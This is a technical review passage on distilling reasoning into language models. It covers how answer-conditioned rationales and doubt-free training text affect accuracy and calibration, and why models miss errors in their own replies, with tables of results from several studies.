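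A writer can depend on the answer without stating it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure this dependence as

$$A = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\Big[H(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, y, z_{<t})\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The measure is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write next. When Peng and colleagues told the writer not to reveal the answer until the end, the trace shared fewer words with the answer but $A$ went up. They argue that a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid mentioning it. Students trained on these traces also did worse.

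This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a similar instruction removed most of the harm. But Lee and colleagues also told the writer to derive the answer from scratch, and their answers were short mathematical results. Peng and colleagues used 10,000 general chat questions, where each "answer" was a complete response. Nobody has tried both instructions on the same data. Peng and colleagues had more success when the writer first outlined the kinds of steps it would take, such as planning, inference or backtracking, without giving any values, and then wrote the full trace from that outline. Students trained on a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on traces that hid the answer.

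### Other models and other tests

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment on seven more models. The last column shows how much the share of traces that state the answer early increases, in percentage points, when the writer sees the answer.

| Model | Before training | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Gap | More early answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 | 26.2 |
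| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.96. A developer can measure the increase in early answers before any training, and the researchers used it to predict the gap for four of the models in advance. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted 17.4 points and measured 17.6. Their prediction for Qwen3-1.7B was 5.4 points too low. Six of the eight rows come from a single training run. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because its accuracy fell below 5% after training on either kind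 of trace.

Answer-conditioned traces also harmed students that had not written them. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on Llama-Nemotron-8B's answer-conditioned traces than when trained on that teacher's blind traces, and 10.2 points lower when the teacher was GLM-Z1-9B. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, the gap averaged 6.9 points but was less stable, with three runs giving 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. In programming, where the writer saw a reference solution and every kept program passed its tests, students lost about 9 points on each of two benchmarks.

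Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the student trained on answer-conditioned mathematics traces scored 40.2% and the blind student 37.6%. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.0% and 54.8% respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the lack of harm to the tests being multiple-choice and needing little derivation. This explanation is less convincing for GPQA, where many questions take several steps.

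Results may differ for training on multiple-choice questions. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) trained students of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy fell when the teacher saw and explained the correct answer to every question. When the teacher saw answers only for the questions it had got wrong, and corrected its reasoning, the students averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for students trained on unaided traces. This small lead disappeared with a smaller token budget at test time.

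### When answer-conditioned rationales help

In other experiments, student models benefited from rationales whose writer knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct R1's traces from the questions and answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.1% on MATH500 after training on these reconstructions, compared with 72.2% after training on R1's real traces and 61.0% after training on its answers. On JEEBench, however, training on the real traces gave a score 10.5 points higher than training on the reconstructions.

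In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for models that hide their reasoning, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. A second model writes a trace from the question and the visible answer, and a third removes signs of how the trace was made. They ran the whole process on one MATH-500 problem. They trained no student on the result and don't claim that the system improves students, so the paper isn't evidence either way.

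*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained students on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from supplied passages. After training on rationales written as in *STaR*, Qwen3-8B scored 51.0% on MuSiQue and 61.3% on 2Wiki, a similar test it had not trained on. It scored 42.6% and 52.1% after training on its own unaided correct traces. The other three students also did better with the *STaR* method on both tests. Some of the difference could come from the number of questions covered, since the *STaR* method also includes those the student failed.

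Four things could explain why answer-conditioned rationales help in some experiments and do harm in others.

**The instruction** has the best evidence, because Lee and colleagues varied it while keeping the problems and the writer the same. It may also explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their writer saw the answer, but they had trained it to imitate traces that R1 wrote without seeing it. When they only prompted a model to fill in the reasoning, it wrote about 1,000 tokens, a sixth of the length of R1's traces. They trained students only on the trained writer's traces, so we don't know how much worse the prompted ones would have been.

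*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter teacher to write explanations that don't depend on already knowing the answer. The teacher sees the solution, and reinforcement learning rewards it for explanations that make the solution more probable to a student model and penalizes steps that the student would be unlikely to generate without the solution. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests, compared with 46.6% for one trained on processed traces from the far larger R1. Most of the gain was on GPQA-Diamond, and the lead on AIME was a single problem. Still, the teacher clearly wrote useful explanations despite seeing the solution.

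**The baseline** also matters. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6% to 82.4% when trained on answer-conditioned traces, but it reached 89.7% on blind ones. Many reports of gains, including Wadhwa and colleagues', compare answer-conditioned rationales with no training or with bare answers. In some cases, Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions beat R1's real traces, though by only one to three points. The baseline can't explain those leads, because R1 wrote its traces blind. Zhang and colleagues credit the removal of backtracking and dead ends from the text.

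The effect of **the student's strength** is harder to judge. In Lee and colleagues' data, models that started with higher accuracy tended to lose more, perhaps because they had better habits to damage. Zhang and colleagues' students did not write long traces to begin with, so they had more to gain. But the increase in early answers still predicts the gap well after allowing for starting accuracy, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost the most when trained on its own traces. Trained on Qwen3-8B's traces instead, it had an average gap of 6.9 points, smaller than Qwen3-8B's 16.2 on the same traces, but its three runs varied too much to settle the question.

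**The task** could matter because some tasks give the student another way to find what the writer knew. In the MuSiQue experiments, the student also had the passages containing the answer. A writer who knows the answer can point to the right passage, and the student can learn to look for it. In mathematics, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Lee and colleagues varied the test but trained only on mathematics and code, so this explanation rests mainly on comparisons between studies.

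Using the answer to write rationales for problems that a model had failed lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in another. Lee and colleagues tried the *STaR* approach, showing Qwen3-8B the answer only on the problems it had failed and adding those rationales to the traces it had written without seeing the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when they left the failed problems out. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding the rationales lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Li, Shi and colleagues used the answer to help repair failed attempts, and their full method scored 68.6% on 2Wiki with the repairs and 62.6% without them. Their writer revised the student's own attempt using the passages, and the new trace became a lesson only if a frozen copy of the student could find the right answer with its help.

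## Does removing doubt from the training text make a model overconfident?

Answer-conditioned rationales tend to express little doubt because their writer can already see the solution. Polished solutions also express little doubt because their writers remove it. Student models trained on such text write with more certainty. To find out whether they also become overconfident, we have to separate three things that researchers call confidence.

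### Three kinds of confidence

| What researchers measure | Example for 17 × 24 |
|---|---|
| Doubt voiced while reasoning | "Wait, 4 × 7 is 28." |
| Confidence stated on request | "408. Confidence: 90%." |
| Probability of the answer | The model gives the token 408 a probability of 0.9, or writes 408 in nine of ten attempts |

A model can write "wait" in every paragraph and still state 99% confidence at the end. Calibration applies only to the last two rows, because the others don't give a number to compare with accuracy.

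The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

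ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A model that always states 95% has an ECE of 0.65 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.15 if it is right 80% of the time, so higher accuracy alone can lower ECE. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 71 answers right. If it had stated 71% every time, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

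### How doubt disappears from the training text

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues measured how seeing the solution affects the doubt a model expresses. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a set of 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted how often its responses used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

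| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Average tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The solution without its trace greatly raised the score but removed only an eighth of the doubt words. The full solution removed almost all of them. This was partly because responses were shorter, but doubt words also fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

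The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without help and another on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Both copies learned only from correct responses, yet the second lost more than half of its accuracy on AIME24. Missing doubt may not be the only cause. The guided responses were also about a sixth as long as the others, and they were written with access to the answer. Lee and colleagues found that such access can do harm by putting the answer ahead of the steps.

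Accuracy also fell when the student generated the training text. Kim and colleagues tested SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation in which only the teacher is given the solution. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average scores more likely. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO lowered the score by about 40% when the teacher was given the full solution, and by less when the solution's reasoning trace was removed.

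Qwen3-8B's outputs contained even more expressions of doubt before training, and fewer after training with either GRPO or SDPO. Its accuracy stayed about level under GRPO, so some of the doubt could be removed without making the model less accurate. Accuracy fell under SDPO, which removed more of the doubt.

The teacher stayed fixed in these runs. When the researchers let it change slowly along with the student, responses became even shorter and accuracy fell further. They describe this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident.

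Kim and colleagues tested the words more directly by running GRPO with a penalty on every doubt word, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. No teacher saw a solution in this test, so it is better evidence that the words matter. But "wait" and "check" often introduce a real check, and the penalty may have removed those checks along with the doubt.

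### Why brief reasoning worked in chemistry

Earlier work with SDPO had found the opposite in chemistry, where responses became shorter, expressed less doubt and were more often correct. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same set. Their mathematics set has 14,000 different problems, and they tested on problems from outside that set.

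The researchers tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training scores fell behind GRPO's. On AIME24 and MATH500, which it had not trained on, SDPO hurt performance most when it had the fewest training problems. Apparently, a student model can solve familiar types of problem without expressing doubt, but loses accuracy on new ones.

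### Removing doubt without showing the solution

The companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, avoids the problem of a writer who knows the answer. As described earlier, its models learned from 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The table gives the number of AIME24's 30 problems that each model solved:

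| Model | Before | After training without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

With so few problems, the smallest drops could be due to chance, but all five models did worse. The table compares each model before and after training and doesn't include copies trained on ordinary traces, but the first paper found that training on 800 ordinary traces barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's scores.

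The same researchers also added doubt to failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models. They cut each attempt off partway through, inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the remark didn't identify the mistake. When the cut came late in an attempt, continuing without the remark almost never led to the right answer. Blocking doubt words while a model was answering lowered accuracy by around 10%, and models sometimes still expressed doubt in other words.

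Training on text full of doubt helped some models and harmed others. In a public set of 800 traces, "wait" appears 77 times per response on average. Training on this set multiplied the AIME24 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models by up to 2.6, while other models of similar size and starting accuracy got much worse. Before training, the models that got worse assigned far lower probabilities to words such as "wait" where the traces used them.

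None of these experiments measured calibration. The researchers counted correct answers and words expressing doubt, but they did not compare the models' confidence with their accuracy.

### Does voiced doubt mark wrong answers?

Doubt voiced by a reasoning model is only a weak warning that the model is wrong, so removing it from the training text removes only a weak warning. The companion paper found that when reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, they were on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time, averaged over four models. The paper argues that these false alarms are worth having, because some errors produce no visible contradiction to prompt a correction.

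*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on six benchmarks and used GPT-4o to label the behavior in 15,282 responses. Reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as comparable instruction-following models. But on text questions, responses that expressed doubt were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't.

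Doubt may not have caused the errors, because hard questions produce both doubt and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, they found no measurable difference in accuracy between responses that voiced doubt and those that didn't. For the version without long reasoning, accuracy was still 9 points lower when a response voiced doubt.

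Certainty that matched the strength of the reasoning was a much better sign of a right answer. GPT-4o judged whether each response was cautious where its argument was weak and firm where it was strong. Models were right 99.6% of the time when it found this match and 20.0% when it didn't. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because GPT-4o was also given the correct answer and could have used it to decide whether they matched. Its ratings didn't depend only on the answer, though, since it found a match in only 3.4% of the text responses that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

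Reasoning models showed this match no more often than the others (66.1% against 67.9% on MATH-500), so the training that made doubt so much more common did little to put it in the right places. The difference in voiced doubt was already present after supervised fine-tuning alone. Of two versions of OLMo-3-7B fine-tuned from the same base model, the one trained for reasoning voiced doubt in 33.1% of responses and the one trained to follow instructions did so in 1.0%.

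This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result, because a doubt can prompt a useful check even if most doubts are unfounded. Kim and colleagues changed how much doubt a model voiced and observed the effect on accuracy, while Nyandwi and colleagues compared responses without altering them.

Some doubts in a reasoning trace may also come too late to affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in a trace where the model's answer is settled, and found that "wait" and "but" are among the most common sentence openings both before and after it. Hedging in final answers is also a poor guide to whether they are correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

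### Calibration after distillation

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy self-distillation in which the model ends each response with a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher is given extra information, such as the solution, so a value near 1 can be accurate for the teacher. The student learns to write the same value without that information, even when it would solve the problem only half the time and the right value would be 0.5.

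They tested SDPO and a related method, SDFT, on science questions:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 0.157 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, before | 33.8% | 83.1% | 0.492 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 0.429 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 0.286 |

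After distillation, the students' stated confidence rose in every case, including four more on a tool-use task, but their accuracy rose by more. The gap between the two therefore shrank every time, as did expected calibration error (ECE). The students remained overconfident, but less so than before. These figures support the claim that distillation raises stated confidence, but not the paper's broader conclusion that it makes overconfidence worse.

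In one case, confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After SDFT on the tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 99.6%. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence in only 8.5%, down from 39.6%, because most pairs were now ties. On the same task, that share rose from 35.1% to 50.3% for Olmo.

To reduce overconfidence, Zhang, Peng and colleagues have the student attempt each problem several times, then replace the confidence stated in the training text with the student's success rate. A student that succeeds in three of eight attempts learns to write 0.375. On the tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's average confidence fell to 69.9%, within a point of its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.321 to 0.228, with no loss of accuracy. The method doesn't change the reasoning text, so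 a student can learn to state its confidence more accurately without learning to express more doubt.

When developers discard failed attempts, as they usually do, the training data no longer show the model's success rate. The confidence number is also a very small part of a long response, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives the number's tokens extra weight in the loss when training Qwen3-14B.

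### Imitation or reward?

Pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated, but later training tends to make them less so. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. On MMLU, the instruction-tuned versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error was 0.13 higher. Using the chatbot conversation format raised the error by almost 0.03 more.

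The format affects a model's confidence partly because it shows who gave the answer. The researchers showed each model a question with one of the four options already chosen, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own reply, by an average of 18 points when they gave percentages and 27 points when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without any training.

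Instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning with training on rewards or preferences, so this comparison doesn't show which of them is responsible. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, blame the rewards. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 70% of them is yes. If it gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average supervised loss is

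$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the calibrated value. If training instead rewards each right answer with one point, the average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. This keeps rising until $q = 1$, so the best policy is to say yes every time.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes".

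| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning led to far better calibration than the reward-based methods. The model was already overconfident after its developers' own reinforcement learning, and the reward-based methods failed to fix this but did not raise its expected calibration error. The training data also included examples of judging whether an answer is correct, which ordinary fine-tuning data lack.

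Not every reward method causes overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance outcomes and traced the overconfidence to GRPO's standard normalization of rewards within each group. Expected calibration error was 0.24 with that normalization, and below 0.01 without it or with two other reinforcement learning methods.

Developers can also reward calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward of $z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1, so it gets a higher reward for stating its confidence accurately. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that the model writes, so a model that nearly always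 states 0.95 gets little practice with anything lower.

### Answers compared with rationales

Training on bare answers doesn't always cause overconfidence. Xie and colleagues' argument doesn't require any reasoning in the training text, and on their four tasks with fixed labels, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.165 to 0.022. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on the decision token alone brought confidence closer to accuracy. Models trained with GRPO to reason first were about 3% more accurate but still gave most decisions a probability near 1.

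Training on answers alone made a model overconfident in the closest thing to a matched comparison. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, either on the answers alone or with a rationale by GPT-3.5 before each answer, using the same training settings. At test time they sampled ten responses per question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. On the five tasks where rationales improved calibration most, mainly arithmetic word problems, the average expected calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.506 after training on answers and 0.059 after training on rationales. Before training, it was 0.122 without rationales and 0.105 with them.

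Across all 18 tasks, rationales improved calibration on 12 but lowered accuracy on 11. The change in ECE had a correlation of 0.97 with the change in accuracy, so much of the benefit may come from getting more answers right. The benefit probably doesn't come from learning to doubt, since these rationales were short solutions, not long reasoning traces.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict with the results on fixed labels. A student model can often pick a news category in one step, and it then learns sensible probabilities from the frequencies in the data. It usually can't solve a multi-step word problem that way. The starting models also differed. LLaMA-2-7B was a well-calibrated pretrained model, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already overconfident.

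The choice of measure can also reverse a result. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually made the probability of the answer's tokens less well calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. This may be because the token probability is $p(y \mid z, x)$ in the sum over rationales from the start of the report, so it depends on the rationale the model has already written. Once a model has written "340 + 68 =", it gives 408 a probability close to 1, and it would give 398 an equally high probability after writing "340 + 58 =". Agreement between samples also reflects the uncertainty about which rationale the model will write.

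For long reasoning traces, the evidence comes from finished models that differ in more than one way. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, mostly long traces. On AIME problems, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.752 for the Instruct model and 0.240 for the distilled one. Accuracy was also much higher for the distilled model, at 65.7% against 9.7%, so a model that always stated 85 to 90% confidence would show about the same improvement in ECE. But the distilled model also had a higher AUROC, 0.813 against 0.695, which better accuracy alone wouldn't explain.

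On short factual questions, the model trained on traces was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.702 on SimpleQA compared with 0.623. Accuracy was low for both models. Despite its training on long traces full of "wait", it declined to answer 76 times across two factual tests, while the instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 times. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports better calibration for reasoning models even on knowledge questions where accuracy was similar, and attributes this to how they adjust their confidence as they reason. The two studies used different models and tests, so the effect on factual questions remains unsettled.

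A model's reasoning can also get worse while its calibration improves. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on a teacher's medical reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE). The share of faulty steps in its reasoning rose from 30.6% to 50.3%.

No published study appears to have measured calibration after training the same student separately on bare answers, polished solutions and traces that include expressions of doubt, all for the same questions. Kim and colleagues' two sets of 800 correct responses would be a natural starting point, but the students trained on them differ by 31 points in accuracy on AIME24. ECE alone would therefore make the less accurate student look overconfident even if both stated the same confidence. A fair test would also have to compare them on questions they answer equally well.

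## Why do models leave their own mistakes uncorrected?

Training text that leaves out doubt usually leaves out mistakes too, so a student model gets no examples of correcting one. If the student doesn't correct its own error, it may lack the ability to recognize or repair it, or it may have the ability and not use it. A model that lacks the ability has to learn something new, while one that isn't using it may need only a different prompt or a little training.

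### The same error in two places

One way to separate the two is to check whether a model corrects an error when someone else makes it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this on 14 models, none of which wrote long reasoning traces in the tests. The same error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model had to continue as if it had written the error itself. Another model then judged whether the final answer was right.

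Tsui calls the difference between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

If a model corrects 90% of errors in the user's message and 30% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The blind spot is 0 if the model corrects both equally often and 1 if it corrects only the user's errors.

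The benchmark has three datasets. The last three columns show how often the models reached the right answer, averaged over all 14:

| Dataset | Items | Source of the errors | User's message | Own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A program that writes trivial errors, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | GPT-4.1, told to put one mistake into the solution of a word problem | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
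| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 really wrote for competition problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across all models and datasets, but models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. Tsui also tested two closed models, whose parameters aren't public. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message, but only 42.7% in its own reply.

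Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures on trivial questions, because a model that corrects a user's arithmetic can produce the right answer. The model may instead stop because "The answer is 3" is already a complete reply, so some of the failures on this dataset could come from a tendency to keep replies short.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model corrects errors overall. On the competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 0.89, but it also missed more than four fifths of the errors in the user's message. Lack of ability was therefore a larger obstacle than the blind spot for that model on those problems.

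### Are missing corrections in the training text to blame?

Tsui traces the blind spot to the data that developers use after pretraining. People who write example responses rarely leave a mistake in and then correct it, and people who compare responses tend to prefer polished ones. Synthetic data imitates both the examples and the preferences. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward a response with a mistake in the middle if the final answer is right.

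Counts of correction words such as "wait" support the first step of this argument. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets have a median of zero per example, while two large sets of reasoning traces have medians of 30 and 170. Models trained on reasoning traces also have little or no blind spot. But this is only a correlation. Reasoning traces are also much longer than ordinary responses, and the models trained on them differ in many other ways.

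Tsui therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces of up to 1,024 tokens each, which cut the average blind spot by 76.0%.

| Dataset | Own reply, before | Own reply, after | User's message, before | User's message, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
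| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% | 0.89 | 0.21 |

On two datasets, the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which lowers the blind spot even if the model corrects its own errors no more often. Most of the reduction, however, came from the model correcting itself more often. If the rate for users' errors on SCLI5 had stayed at 79.7%, the blind spot would still have fallen to 0.22, instead of 0.09.

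The model improved on mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the traces were about other subjects, so it must have learned a general habit from them. Two larger-scale examples support this. DeepSeek's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, trained on R1's traces, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the models Tsui compared them with.

The fine-tuning experiment, unlike the word count, shows that adding this data reduces the blind spot. It doesn't show that a lack of such data caused the blind spot. Reasoning traces also teach a model to write more steps, which could help by itself. Tsui trained another version with part of the traces removed and attributes a large share of the benefit to the corrections. That version still included text that eliminates wrong multiple-choice options, which is a lot like correcting a mistake.

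Experiments on reasoning models also link words such as "Wait" to self-correction. After a trivial error in its own reply, Phi-4-reasoning-plus began its continuation with "Wait," 86% of the time. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them could solve. The models usually recovered from inserted errors and irrelevant text, though recovery sometimes more than tripled the length of their reasoning. When another model reworded the reasoning without changing its content, the reasoning contained fewer expressions of doubt and accuracy fell. Rewording also changes the style in other ways, so the reduced doubt may not be the only cause of the drop.

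### What "Wait" can and can't show

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two harder datasets. These words supply no arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to make most of the corrections.

Qwen3 gives the clearest case, because the same parameters can run with reasoning on or off. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. When "Wait" was added with reasoning off, it corrected 86.8%. The model had learned to correct itself with reasoning on, but rarely did so with reasoning off unless "Wait" was added. Adding corrections to the training data may therefore not help if their format differs from the one the model uses later.

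However, "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed course after "Wait" would never be penalized for a false alarm. In normal use, most steps are right, and a model that added the word everywhere could abandon correct answers.

### Who seems to have made the error

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' internal states are made up of numbers, and Tsui found a direction in them that reflects whether an error belongs to the user or to the model. While the model processed an error in its own reply, Tsui shifted its state along that direction to make it more like the state for a user's error.

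On GSM8K-SC, this shift raised Llama's correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% for errors that really were in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone, but shifting along it also raised Llama's rate from 13.6% to 48.6% on the trivial errors and from 2.0% to 13.4% on the competition problems. A shift of the same strength raised Qwen's rate on GSM8K-SC from 19.0% to 31.4%.

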